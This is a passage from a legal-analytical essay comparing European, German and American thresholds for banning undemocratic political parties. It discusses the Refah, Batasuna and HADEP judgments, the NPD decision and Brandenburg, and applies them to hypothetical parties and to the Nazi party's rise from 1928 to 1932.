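This definition suits a party that seeks power through elections. If such a party wins a majority, its opponents may have no later chance to stop it, because the party would control the ministries that enforce a ban. The last safe date to act therefore depends on the election, and a state that waited for the first undemocratic bill would act too late.

However, the definition makes a party's right to exist depend on forecasts. The Chamber had relied on election results and on how close Refah was to power. The Grand Chamber added the poll, though it acknowledged that some polls are uncertain. Kovler found such figures "rather strange in a legal text". His objection was reasonable for the projection of 67%, which looked about four years ahead and was three times Refah's last general election result. The same poll's figure of 38% for an immediate election was more reliable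 and might have been enough by itself. Parties with less than 10% of the national vote got no seats, so a party could win a majority in parliament with well under half of the votes.

The judges also assumed rather quickly that Refah could have established its model of society if it had governed without a coalition partner. They did not discuss what might have stopped it, such as the Constitutional Court, which was strong enough in 1998 to dissolve the largest party in the country.

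### The case against the ban

In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Sir Nicolas Bratza* (2001), the three judges agreed with the majority that secularism was vital to Turkish democracy and that the "just order" meant a state founded on religious norms. But they did not think a dozen acts and statements proved that Refah was a threat.

The dissenters went through the Turkish court's evidence item by item. Erbakan's speeches on legal systems were extracts from longer addresses, and he had made them more than four years before the ban. The Turkish judges had also cited against him a January 1997 decree that adjusted public employees' working hours for Ramadan. Every minister had agreed to it, including those from the other coalition party, and governments had taken similar decisions since 1981 without objection. In the dissenters' view, the evidence amounted to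 isolated events from very different settings, spread over about six years.

The dissenters were also struck by how little the state had done about these statements at the time. Prosecutors never charged Erbakan or his two vice-chairmen. They investigated one of Erbakan's speeches but decided it contained no offence. With one exception, they began to prosecute other members only after the proceedings against the party had started. The majority replied that anti-secular speech was no longer a crime, and that Refah itself had wanted it decriminalised. The dissenters thought this supported their view, since the state was dissolving a party over statements its members could lawfully make.

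Their main argument was that there was no compelling evidence that Refah had taken any step towards its undemocratic aims, before or during its year in office. It had not introduced separate legal systems, begun to build a religious state or encouraged violence.

The Grand Chamber answered that Refah had governed with a centre-right partner, and that it would have been unrealistic to wait until the party could write such aims into a coalition programme. This is partly convincing, because a party that needs its partner's votes has good reason to keep quiet about plans the partner would reject. A year of moderation is therefore weak evidence of what the party would do if it governed alone. Yet the judges gave that year almost no weight, and they also discounted the expulsions because these came late. It is hard to see how Refah could have shown that it was harmless once the case had begun.

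The dissenters' position has the opposite weakness. They wanted to see steps towards undemocratic aims, but a party that needs a majority to take those steps can take them only after winning one. They do not explain how a state could stop a party that waits until then. The Court's majority therefore has the better argument on timing, at least if one accepts its reading of Refah's aims.

The dissenters are more persuasive on proportionality. The majority was reassured that nearly all of Refah's members of parliament kept their seats. The dissenters replied that the party was itself an applicant and that the ban had destroyed it. They also thought the proper response to an unlawful speech was to investigate the speaker. The Grand Chamber listed reasons why the effects of the ban were limited, but it did not ask whether measures against individuals would have been enough.

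The majority and the dissenters drew different conclusions from Refah's size. The majority took the party's votes as a sign that it was dangerous. The dissenters cited its long history and large membership to show how much more was at stake than in earlier cases. Both conclusions are sound, because a large party is better able to carry out its plans and dissolving it takes more away from voters. The three points of the Strasbourg test cover only the danger. The Grand Chamber could have considered the loss to voters under proportionality, but it did not mention Refah's voters there.

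### Small parties and violent ones

Refah is an exception in a long series of cases that Turkey lost. The dissenters noted how young the earlier parties had been when the state moved against them, and a later case, HADEP, fits into the same comparison:

| Party | Age when ban proceedings began | Strasbourg ruling |
|---|---|---|
| United Communist Party | 10 days | Violation, 1998 |
| Socialist Party | Within two weeks | Violation, 1998 |
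| Freedom and Democracy Party (ÖZDEP) | Within four months | Violation, 1999 |
| HADEP | Almost five years | Violation, 2010 |
| Refah | Almost fourteen years | No violation, 2003 |

When the Strasbourg court protects a party, it mostly gives reasons other than the party being too new or too small to be dangerous.

Turkey's ban on the United Communist Party is the clearest example of a state acting early. The party was preparing for a general election when the prosecutor applied for the ban. The Turkish court dissolved it for having "communist" in its name and for distinguishing between a Kurdish and a Turkish nation in its programme. In Strasbourg, Turkey argued that a state defending its territorial integrity need not show that a risk of violence is real, current or imminent. The European Court of Human Rights did not adopt this argument in *United Communist Party of Turkey and Others v.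 Turkey* (1998). It found that the party wanted to solve the Kurdish problem peacefully and democratically, as democratic debate is meant to allow.

The judges also could not check the programme against the party's conduct, because the party had not had time to do anything. A state that acts this early cannot know what a party will be able to do, and it gives up the best evidence of what the party wants.

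Turkey had cited the case of the German Communist Party (KPD) as a precedent. The KPD was banned in 1956 and complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints at the time. The Commission rejected the complaint in 1957, saying that the KPD's declarations envisaged a dictatorship of the proletariat that would destroy Convention rights. The Court accepted that this made the KPD a different kind of party. In *Refah* it said it would complete its Article 11 review before deciding whether a party had forfeited protection by trying to destroy the rights of others. A party like the KPD could therefore now argue in Strasbourg that it was too weak to be an imminent danger.

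The next two cases, Socialist Party and ÖZDEP, turned on similar questions about the Kurds. Law and Pluralism's *Socialist Party and Others v. Turkey*, from a case-law database at the University of Milano-Bicocca, says that the party's chairman had spoken of a Kurdish right to secede. The judges understood him to mean that a federal state would need the Kurds' free consent in a referendum. According to Law and Pluralism, they read ÖZDEP's programme in much the same way. The judges were unanimous in both cases.

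The European Court of Human Rights briefly mentioned a party's chances of success in *Yazar* (2002), the case of the pro-Kurdish party HEP, which the Turkish court had dissolved in 1993. The Court found that HEP had not supported violence and that self-determination and language rights are not undemocratic aims. It then remarked that nobody had argued that HEP had a "real chance" of installing a regime that others on the political stage would reject. This is the nearest the Court came in these cases to counting weakness in a party's favour. But the Court was commenting on an argument Turkey had not made, and HEP would probably have won without it because its aims were acceptable.

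In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban for the first time since *Refah*, and party size played no part in its reasoning. Spain's Supreme Court had dissolved two Basque separatist parties, Herri Batasuna and Batasuna, in March 2003 for supporting the armed group ETA. The Strasbourg court repeated the *Refah* test almost word for word, but now required the risk to be "sufficiently and reasonably imminent". It then examined the parties' conduct over eight weeks in summer 2002. At a demonstration led by party leaders, people had shouted "long live ETA military". Towns run by the parties had made ETA members honorary citizens, and a Batasuna representative had told a newspaper that ETA saw the need to use every possible means against the state.

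The judges agreed with the Spanish courts that this came very close to open support for violence and could provoke serious disorder, as it had in the past. They did not ask how many votes the parties received. Vote counts could not have helped Spain's case much, because a Basque separatist party had no prospect of governing the country alone. Imminence meant something different here than in *Refah*. Because ETA was already killing people, Spain did not need to show that ETA's political allies were about to win power.

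The Court confirmed this approach in *HADEP and Demir v. Turkey* (2010). HADEP was another pro-Kurdish party, and the Turkish court dissolved it in March 2003, a month after the Grand Chamber ruled on Refah. It had won 4.17% of the vote in 1995, far below the 10% it needed to enter parliament, though it later controlled 37 municipalities. The Court listed these figures among the facts but did not mention them in its reasoning. The judges considered only whether HADEP had links to the PKK, the Kurdish armed group, as the Turkish court had found.

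The evidence for such links was poor. At a party congress in 1996 a masked man had replaced the Turkish flag with a PKK flag, but he was not a member of HADEP, and the party had condemned the act. Visitors to party offices had been able to watch a television channel that the authorities associated with the PKK. Members had called the army's campaign a "dirty war", which the Strasbourg judges regarded as harsh criticism, not a call to arms. The Turkish court had also relied on alleged offences even though the criminal proceedings over them had been suspended. The Strasbourg judges said that the Turkish court's threshold for dissolving the party was too low, by which they meant its standard of proof. They did not say how large or how close to power a party must be before it can be dissolved.

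Turkey lost another case in January 2016, over its 2009 dissolution of the Democratic Society Party (DTP) for alleged PKK links. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *ECHR condemns Turkey for party dissolution over terror links*, the judges found that the party had not promoted violence and did not deserve so severe a sanction. Law and Pluralism's summary, *Party for a Democratic Society (DTP) and Others v. Turkey*, says more generally that only very serious violations can justify a ban, such as those that threaten political pluralism or the fundamental principles of democracy.

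None of these judgments concerns a peaceful party with undemocratic aims and no prospect of power. Turkey lost because the parties' aims were acceptable or because it had not proved their links to violence, while Spain won because it had proved such links. The rule that a party's danger is imminent only if it has a real chance of power therefore comes from *Refah*, where the party had that chance. In this line of cases, the judges have not yet used the rule to save an undemocratic party because it was too weak.

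They have also not had to say how far they would trust a government that misuses the power to ban. In January 2023 several non-governmental organisations intervened in proceedings before the Turkish Constitutional Court to dissolve the HDP, a later pro-Kurdish party. ARTICLE 19's *3rd Party Intervention in the HDP closure case before the Constitutional Court* (2023) pointed to Article 18 of the Convention, which forbids states to restrict rights for a hidden purpose. The organisations saw a risk that the state was using dissolution to stifle pluralism, and cited the government's interference with the judiciary and Strasbourg's findings in cases brought by HDP members. If they are right, the margin that *Refah* leaves to national authorities on timing becomes harder to justify, because a government that wants to remove a rival will find the danger most imminent when the rival is about to win.

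## How the thresholds compare

The German potentiality test is about probability and sets no deadline, while the Strasbourg imminence test is mainly about time. A party that meets one test may still fail the other, because it could have a slim chance of taking power next month or a good chance of taking it in fifteen years.

Germany has to comply with both its own potentiality test and the European Court of Human Rights' imminence test. If the Federal Constitutional Court banned a party whose success was merely possible, the party could complain to the European Court that the danger was not "sufficiently imminent". The German court has already held, in its NPD judgment, that its conditions are no less strict than those of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court has never had to decide whether it agrees, because the NPD was not banned and Germany has banned no other party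 since 1956.

### The German argument that the tests agree

Some legal scholars read "imminent" strictly, to mean that a state may ban a party only when a concrete danger already exists and the party is about to succeed. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that the Strasbourg judges could not have meant this, since they allow preventive bans and leave states some discretion over the timing.

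The German court also cited the Basque cases. In *Batasuna*, and again in a 2013 judgment on the party Acción Nacionalista Vasca, the European Court had accepted support for terrorism as enough to justify a ban, without weighing the parties' size or the threat they posed to the constitutional order. The German judges concluded that a state does not always have to show that a party is close to success.

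They found further support in cases that governments lost. When the European Court ruled against Turkey over the parties HEP and DEP, and against Bulgaria over the Macedonian organisation Ilinden-Pirin, it remarked that these groups had no real chance of bringing about political change. A party's chances therefore carry some weight with the Court, as they do under the potentiality test. But the remarks do not imply that a state must wait for a concrete danger.

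The last part of the argument is historical. The European Court takes a country's past into account, and the drafters of Germany's rule on party bans wanted early intervention because they remembered the rise of the Nazi party. Waiting until success was probable would defeat that purpose. The judges concluded that there is also a pressing social need to ban a party that meets the German conditions.

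The NPD cited 1999 guidelines from the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, and argued that they allow a state to ban only parties that pursue their aims by force. The judges answered that the guidelines are not binding and that the European Court has not adopted them. Under that court's case law, undemocratic aims can justify a ban even if the party is peaceful.

### Is the German threshold still too low?

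In *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, a 2018 article in the German Law Journal, Schuldt argues that requiring a possible danger still sets a lower threshold than requiring an imminent one, and he disputes each step of the German reasoning. He does think that the NPD judgment brought German law closer to the Convention, and even that Strasbourg's case law saved the party from a ban.

He finds it incomprehensible that a risk to democracy could be imminent when the party's success is not. He is right in ordinary language, but in *Refah* the Grand Chamber treated a danger some years away as imminent, and its phrase "real potential" is rather like the German test. The Constitutional Court was therefore justified in saying that imminence does not require a party to be on the verge of success.

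The *Refah* judgment does not show how far a party's support can fall below Refah's before a state may no longer ban it. Schuldt notes that Refah is the only party the European Court has considered an imminent risk because of its political power. A party with a small but real chance of success might have far less support.

Schuldt is more convincing on the Basque cases. The Strasbourg court requires a party's methods to be legal and democratic and, separately, its aims to be compatible with democracy. The Basque parties failed the condition on methods because of their links to ETA, so the state could ban them whatever their chances of gaining power. In his view, judges need to consider imminence only if a party pursues undemocratic aims peacefully. His account doesn't quite fit the *Batasuna* judgment, in which the court repeated the requirement of an imminent risk. But he is right that a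 case about support for terrorism is very little help in deciding how strong a peaceful party must be before a state may ban it.

Similarly, the remarks about parties with no real chance of success suggest that hopelessness counts against a ban, but it does not follow that any chance above zero is enough to justify one.

Schuldt cites a 2005 judgment about a Romanian communist party, *Partidul Comuniștilor and Ungureanu*. The European Court was willing to consider Romania's experience of totalitarian communism before 1989, but said this could not by itself justify the state's interference. Schuldt adds that such arguments lose force as the totalitarian past recedes, which makes Weimar a weak reason for a ban today. The Romanian case supports his main point, that history cannot replace evidence about the party. His claim about the passage of time is more doubtful, because the Nazis' rise to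 power is still evidence of how a democracy can fail, even if a country may become less fragile over eighty years.

The disagreement over discretion is partly a misunderstanding, because a state has some freedom to decide when to respond to an imminent danger but much less to decide what counts as one. Schuldt stresses that states have only a limited margin of appreciation, and that the *Refah* passage on preventive bans refers to a danger that is "sufficiently established and imminent". The German judges are right that the Grand Chamber left the choice of date largely to Turkey, but it did so after finding that the danger was real.

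The German judges gave good reasons why a state need not wait until a party's success is probable, but those reasons don't establish their conclusion that it may act when success is possible. A European judge could agree with everything the Constitutional Court said about Weimar and still require, for example, that a party have a realistic chance of governing after the next election or two.

Proportionality is another weak point, because the European Court of Human Rights examines it separately and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court does not. The German court replied that the European Court normally considers a ban proportionate once it has found a pressing social need. The German court counted only two exceptions, Turkey's bans on DEP and DTP, in which individual party members had endorsed violence. It said Germany could not have banned those parties either, because isolated statements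 do not show a basic tendency of the whole party.

That answer works for the two cases, but the DTP judgment also mentioned that Turkey could have cut the party's state funding instead of dissolving it. The Basic Law offered the German judges no such alternative in January 2017. Parliament added one that summer, as Schuldt reports, so if Germany banned a party today, the party could ask the Strasbourg court why cutting its funding was not enough.

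Schuldt goes too far when he concludes that the potentiality test appears to contradict the Convention. The European Court reviews particular bans, so the German test would lead to a violation only if the Constitutional Court used it to ban a party whose chances of success were too small or too remote to satisfy the European Court. The Constitutional Court already treats European case law as an aid to interpreting the Basic Law, and it could avoid a conflict by requiring stronger indications of success than the word "possible" suggests.

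### American law: from clear and present danger to Brandenburg

Schuldt compares the *Refah* test to the US Supreme Court's "clear and present danger" test, as Refah's lawyers had done. The American test began with *Schenck v. United States* (1919), in which the justices upheld a conviction for trying to obstruct recruitment with leaflets during the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created a clear and present danger of an evil that Congress may prevent, and he called it a matter of "proximity and degree".

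The evidence in *Schenck* (1919) was slight for a test that sounds as strict as "clear and present danger." The defendants had printed 15,000 copies of a document against conscription and circulated some of them. Its most inciting sentence was a call for readers to do their share to uphold the rights of the people. Later the same year, in *Abrams*, Holmes dissented when his colleagues applied the test to other opponents of the war. He wanted evidence of an immediate danger, or of an intent to bring one about.

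The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to subversive parties in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). A jury had convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to organise a party that taught and advocated the violent overthrow of the government. The trial judge sentenced all but one of them to five years in prison. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait before acting. The entry *Dennis v. United States* in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of free-speech law quotes this question from his opinion.

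Hand's answer was that courts should take "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", and ask whether it justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger. If *G* is the gravity of the harm, *p* its probability and *C* the cost of the restriction, the state may act when

*p* × *G* > *C*.

Under Hand's formula, the graver the harm, the less likely it has to be to justify action. If a court considered the end of democracy a thousand times worse than the suppression of one party, any chance above one in a thousand would be enough. The German test does not make this trade-off. The judges had no doubt that the NPD's aims were grave, but this did not lower the chance of success they required. Timing is also not a factor in Hand's formula, so it can justify acting very early. A harm expected in twenty years counts as much as an equally probable one expected next week.

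Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted the formula in an opinion that three other justices joined. Two more agreed only with the result, and two dissented. Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also rejected probability of success as the criterion, reasoning that even a doomed attempt is an evil that Congress may prevent.

This seems to contradict the formula, which discounts the evil by its improbability. The two are consistent if the evil is the attempt itself. A failed uprising still kills people and damages the country, so the relevant probability is that the revolutionaries will try. Vinson's position therefore resembles the KPD standard, under which the German court could ban a party with no prospect of success, but it is better justified. That justification does not extend easily to a party that seeks power only through elections,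 because a losing campaign does no comparable harm to democracy.

The current American rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm, where twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. He said in a speech that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress the white race. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

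The justices reversed the conviction. They held that a state may not forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is both aimed at producing "imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. They distinguished teaching that violence is morally necessary from preparing a group to commit it. The court did not overrule *Dennis* but reinterpreted it in a footnote as consistent with the new rule. Justice William Douglas wrote that the threats in the earlier cases had been "often loud but always puny".

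*Brandenburg* and *Refah* both use the word "imminent", but the American rule applies it to a crime, while the danger from Refah was an election victory and the laws that would follow, neither of which need involve a crime. Under *Brandenburg*, a party could openly campaign for the end of democracy right up to election day. Holmes had accepted this consequence in a 1925 dissent that Douglas quoted with approval. Holmes wrote that if most of the community eventually came to believe in proletarian dictatorship, free speech meant that such beliefs "should be given their chance and have their way". A supporter of militant democracy would say that a constitution must prevent this outcome.

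*Brandenburg* is only partly comparable to party bans, because it concerns criminal punishment for speech and assembly. The justices did not have to decide whether a state may dissolve a party. The rule also does not protect everything a party's members do. As Douglas noted, the government can still prosecute an active member of a group who knows that it aims to overthrow the government by violence and shares that aim.

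The principle reaches somewhat beyond criminal law. In *Communist Party of Indiana v. Whitcomb* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court used it to strike down a state's requirement that parties take a loyalty oath to appear on the ballot. Since dissolution is a much heavier burden than an oath, American judges would probably apply a test at least as strict before allowing it. Congress did enact something close to a ban, the Communist Control Act of 1954, which outlawed the Communist Party, according to MTSU, but that was fifteen years before *Brandenburg*.

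### Five invented parties

The table below compares how five hypothetical parties would fare under each test. All five want to abolish the free democratic basic order and work systematically towards that aim. Only the tiny violent party uses force, which its leaders organise. The first three columns of results show whether a court would ban the party or accept a ban. The last shows whether an American state could punish the party's leaders for advocating its programme.

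| Party | KPD standard | Potentiality | Strasbourg imminence | *Brandenburg* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny and peaceful | Ban | No ban | Probably a violation | No punishment |
| Tiny and violent | Ban | Ban, as a rule | Ban probably acceptable | Only for inciting imminent crimes |
| 12% and growing | Ban | Probably a ban | Uncertain | No punishment |
| 40%, in opposition | Ban | Ban | Ban probably acceptable | No punishment |
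| In coalition government | Ban | Ban | Acceptable if it may soon govern alone | No punishment |

Popular support matters only in the two middle columns. It makes no difference under the KPD standard, because aims and activity are enough to ban a party, or under *Brandenburg*, because a party does not incite crime by becoming popular.

The German result is the clearest in the table for the tiny peaceful party, since the judges saw the NPD in roughly this way. The Strasbourg result is less certain, since no undemocratic party has yet won a case there merely because it was weak.

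It is unclear whether there would be enough evidence to ban the tiny violent party. German judges would have to find a general tendency to violence in the party itself, which they did not find in the NPD. Strasbourg judges would also look for more than isolated statements like those in the DEP and DTP cases. An American prosecutor could charge the attackers and organisers with ordinary crimes without relying on *Brandenburg*.

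The German and European tests are most likely to give different results for the party with 12%. Its support is rising and it has seats and money, so a German court could hardly call its success entirely unlikely. But the Strasbourg judges might think a ban came too soon. Refah was at a similar stage around 1990, and the Grand Chamber did not blame Turkey for waiting. That is a warning to any government that wants to act at this stage, though the Grand Chamber did not rule that a ban in 1990 would have violated the Convention. The judges might see a ban differently if the party had a good chance of entering a coalition after the next election.

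Whether a party with 40% of the vote can govern depends on the electoral system and the other parties. Turkey's 10% threshold made it easier for Refah to win a majority of seats. Germany's usual threshold is 5%. If seats are shared in proportion to votes among the parties that clear the threshold, a party with 40% gets a majority only when the excluded parties have won more than 20% between them. Otherwise it needs an ally. If every other party refused to work with it, it could remain in opposition for years, and its lawyers could argue that the danger was large but not imminent. This would be a weak defence under the German test, because a party with so much influence could undermine the basic order without governing.

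The coalition party looks most like Refah, but that case depended on Refah's prospect of governing alone. A junior partner with 12% of the vote and no prospect of a majority would be harder to judge. It might control the police or the courts through a single ministry, which is more immediate power than a large opposition party has. But its partners could dismiss it or bring down the government, and the European Court has not said how much weight it would give that restraint.

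## The costs of acting too early and too late

A government deciding whether to apply for a ban has to consider how dangerous the party is, whether a ban would remove the danger, and what harm the ban itself would do.

### A simple model

The following calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers, and no court uses it. It adds one factor to Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the probability (*p*) and gravity (*G*) of a harm against the cost of acting (*C*) but takes for granted that acting works. Let *f* be the share of the risk that a ban would still remove. A ban is then worth its cost only if

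*f* × *p* × *G* > *C*.

Suppose that the end of democracy counts as a loss of 100, and that the state could ban the same party at any of three dates:

| Date | *p* | *f* | Benefit of a ban | *C* | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5 | No |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 25 | No |

At the early date, a ban would nearly destroy the party, but the party would probably have failed anyway. At the late date, the party will probably succeed, and a ban would hardly slow it down while taking away the first choice of millions of voters. Only the middle date passes, and only narrowly. If the harm from a ban at that date were 15 instead of 10, no date would pass, and the state should never ban this party, even though the party's chance of ending democracy eventually reaches 60%.

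The answer depends heavily on *G*, which nobody can measure. Someone who thinks the end of democracy would be ten times worse, and so sets *G* at 1,000, would ban the party at the first opportunity. *f* is just as uncertain. It may be negative if a ban radicalises the party's supporters or makes martyrs of its leaders, because the ban would then increase the risk, and no value of *G* could justify it.

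Neither court tests *f* separately, although *f* was part of the German judges' worry about unenforceable bans. Once a party's success is possible, German law requires a ban whether or not the ban would work.

### Waiting for information

Even a ban whose benefit exceeds its cost can be a mistake if the state would do better by waiting to see whether the party grows. Suppose that of every ten parties like the one at the early date, nine fade away and one reaches the middle stage. This fits the table, since a tenth of 0.2 is 0.02. Banning all ten early would bring a benefit of 18 at a cost of 50. Waiting and banning only the one that grew would bring a benefit of 12 at a cost of 10.

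If each early ban did much less harm, at 1.7 units, banning all ten parties would do 17 units of harm and bring a net gain of 1. Waiting would still be better, with a net gain of 2, because it avoids banning nine harmless parties. Banning early would be the better policy only if each early ban did less than 1.6 units of harm.

The NPD peaked in 1969 and then dwindled without being banned. A government that had banned the party at its peak might have believed ever afterwards that it had saved the country, because it would never have seen the party decline without a ban.

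But waiting helps only if the state can still act in time once it knows more. The NPD case took just over three years from application to judgment. If a party needs ten years to get from the early stage to the late one, the government can watch it for a while and still obtain a ruling at the middle stage. If the party needs only three years, the government has to apply at the early stage, when the party has one chance in fifty, and hope the case is stronger by the time the judges decide. Fast growth and slow courts both force the state to rely on forecasts.

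### The Nazi party in 1928, 1930 and 1932

Germany's rule on party bans was a response to the Nazi party. When would the potentiality test have allowed a ban on that party? Its aims would not have been in doubt, and it worked towards them systematically, but its chance of success is less certain. *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1932*, the official election table, gives the basic figures for judging that chance. The percentages below are calculated from the table's vote counts, and the last two columns are estimates of what a court would find.

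| Election | Share of vote | Seats | Success through elections | Success by force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 | Probably "entirely unlikely" | Probably enough for a ban |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 | Possible | Enough for a ban |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 | Possible and near | Enough for a ban |

In 1928 the Nazi party seemed to be fading. Running with allies, it had won about 6.5% of the vote in May 1924 and 3.0% that December. This time it won about 2.6%, while the Communists won four times as many votes and 54 seats. A judge applying the factors on the 2017 list would have found little to suggest that the Nazis could win power through elections, even though their share was twice the NPD's in 2013.

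The other route to a ban would have been much more promising, because the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) treats a party's use of force as in itself a weighty indication that the party could succeed. The Nazi party had tried to seize power in Munich in November 1923, and a court had convicted Hitler of treason for it. The party also had a uniformed force, the SA, which fought political opponents in the streets. Because the SA belonged to the party, its violence would have been easy to trace to the party, unlike the violence in the NPD case.

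The party's lawyers could have answered that the putsch was almost five years old, that the leadership had since promised to take power only by legal means, and that the Communists started fights too. Hitler repeated the promise under oath in September 1930, at the trial of three army officers. The presiding judge said that whether the party had treasonable aims was a matter for another trial.

Judges today would probably give such promises little weight. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 59/1952* (1952) described how modern revolutionaries work through many seemingly legal acts and even swear oaths on the constitution, and it named Hitler as the example. But today's judges would know what Hitler went on to do. In 1928 the same rule on force would probably also have caught the Communists, who had their own fighting league. A state that applied it consistently would have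 banned two parties that together had about 13% of the vote, and it would have had more reason to worry about the Communists.

By September 1930 the Nazis were the second-largest party in parliament, and nobody could have called their success entirely unlikely. Unlike the NPD in 2017, they were not isolated. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning held confidential talks with Hitler that October and explored whether his Centre Party could work with the Nazis. Later talks failed because the Nazis insisted on leading the government.

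The authorities also had plenty of evidence by then. In May 1930 the Prussian interior minister described the party's campaign in detail in the *Memorandum of the Prussian Ministry of the Interior on Nazi Agitation*, reporting that even small districts had several meetings almost every day. Another Prussian memorandum of that year, which Kempner (1983) published in *Der verpaßte Nazi-Stopp* (roughly, "The Missed Chance to Stop the Nazis"), called the party a treasonable association. Brüning nevertheless acted against the party only reluctantly, and a legal test cannot help if the people who have to apply it hope to use the party.

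In July 1932 the Nazis would have met any of the European tests, but a ban would have been very hard to carry out. More than 13 million people had voted for them. Together with the Communists they held 319 of the 608 seats, so the parties that might have supported a ban no longer had a majority. The government had banned the SA in April, but a new chancellor lifted the ban in June.

The Nazis won 18.3% of the vote in 1930, close to the 16.88% that Refah won in 1991. Refah took almost five years from that result to lead a government, and Turkey waited more than five years to apply for a ban. Hitler became chancellor less than two and a half years after the 1930 election. His party's share had just dropped to 33.1% in November 1932, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*. Anyone who judged the danger by the latest trend would have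 been wrong in 1928 and at the end of 1932.

The pace of the courts would have mattered greatly. If a case had taken as long as the NPD's, an application right after the 1928 election would have led to a judgment in the summer of 1931. An application after the 1930 election would have led to one in the autumn of 1933, months after Hitler took office. The case against the Socialist Reich Party took only eleven months. At that speed, an application in September 1930 could have produced a ban in August 1931.

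A ban might not have saved the Republic. The authorities had already banned the Nazi party once, after the putsch, and in May 1924 Nazis and their allies won 32 seats on a joint list. Thorsten Kingreen argues that the Constitutional Court uses Weimar uncritically. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* reports that he points to newer research that disputes whether the Nazis dismantled democracy legally and puts more weight on the lack of democratic spirit in the 1930s. If that research is right, *f* was lower than the usual account suggests. Politicians who wanted an authoritarian government could have sought one without the Nazi party, although it might have been much less murderous.

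### The Socialist Reich Party

The Socialist Reich Party (SRP) shows the opposite problem, because West Germany banned it so early that nobody can know how dangerous it would have become. Committed Nazis founded it in 1949. In its 1952 statement, the court said that the leadership consisted mainly of former active Nazis, who appointed party officials instead of letting members elect them. The court called the party a classic case for a ban. Its stated reasons were the party's aims, methods and kinship with the Nazi party, not its chances of success.

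The SRP won 11.0% of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951 and 7.7% in Bremen that October, according to the German archive portal Archivportal-D. It reached 30% in some local constituencies (German History in Documents and Images, *Das Aktionsprogramm der Sozialistischen Reichspartei (SRP)*). But its support was concentrated in the north, and estimates of its membership range from about 10,000 to 35,000. Low (2018), in *The Centre Cannot Hold*, thinks that neither the SRP nor the Communists could realistically have threatened West German democracy at the time.

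Low may be right, but the 2017 potentiality test requires less than a realistic threat. The SRP was two years old and growing, and mainstream parties were trying to recruit its deputies. A court could hardly have called its success entirely unlikely, so it would probably have banned the party under that test too. The ban would have been harder to defend under the imminence test in Strasbourg, because the party had no prospect of governing the country soon.

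On election results alone, the SRP of 1951 looked more threatening than the Nazi party of 1928, because its share of the vote was rising while the Nazis' was falling. This comparison should make courts cautious about forecasts, especially for young parties.

### What happened after bans

The SRP ban is the best example of a ban that kept a party from re-forming. The party's leaders saw the judgment coming and tried to prepare a successor. *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD nach den Verbotsurteilen des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2013), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, traces what happened to these efforts. In November 1952, within weeks of the ban, officials in Lower Saxony excluded 61 voters' groups from the local elections as fronts for the party. The last attempt at a successor collapsed in the summer of 1953, before it could stand in the federal election.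 By then the former leaders had quarrelled and many members had joined a rival far-right party. The SRP's chairman went abroad and did paid work for the West German domestic intelligence service.

The Bundestag's research service regards the ban as the start of a long period in which the far right was marginal. Later far-right groups had to moderate their language to avoid being banned too, which made them less attractive to radical voters. This supports Hogan's argument in *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II* (2022) that the threat of a ban restrains parties even if the state never carries it out. He thinks a vague threshold restrains them more than a clear one, because a party that knows where the line is can stay just short of it. But a vague threat may also silence radicals who pose no danger to democracy.

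Other parties also helped to absorb the SRP's supporters, competing for its 366,790 voters by adopting some of its positions and recruiting some of its officials. One of them, the German Party, led the government of Lower Saxony after the 1955 election. The ban destroyed an openly Nazi organisation but also moved more respectable parties to the right, so whether it succeeded depends on which effects one counts.

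The Communist Party (KPD) shrank from about 70,000 members before its ban in 1956 to about 12,000 by the end of the decade, and survived underground with East German help. Former members still won seats on local councils, and some became mayors. The ban must have contributed to the party's decline but cannot explain all of it, since its share of the vote had already fallen from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953.

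In Turkey, bans did not keep the banned politicians' successors out of power. O'Donohue and Tecimer describe the sequence in Verfassungsblog's *Why Party Bans Often Don't Work* (2024). Refah's members had a new party, the Virtue Party, ready before the court dissolved Refah in January 1998. The court banned the Virtue Party in 2001. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, and his allies then founded the AKP, which called itself conservative and democratic rather than Islamist. In 2002 it won 34% of the vote and, because of the 10% threshold, nearly 66% of the seats. The Strasbourg judges had thought Refah might win this kind of single-party majority.

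If the purpose of the Refah ban was to make religious politicians accept the secular constitution, it may have worked for a while. The AKP had dropped Refah's open commitment to an Islamic order, and the bans may have been one reason. The later erosion of Turkish democracy under Erdoğan makes the ban look worse, though nobody knows whether Refah would have done better in his place.

The 2008 case against the AKP is easier to judge. When the prosecutor applied for a ban in March, the party had already won two general elections, most recently with 46.6% of the vote, and a nationwide local election. His evidence included a newspaper interview in which Erdoğan said that Islam and democracy could coexist harmoniously. Six of the eleven judges voted for a ban, one fewer than the law required, although ten voted to cut the party's state funding.

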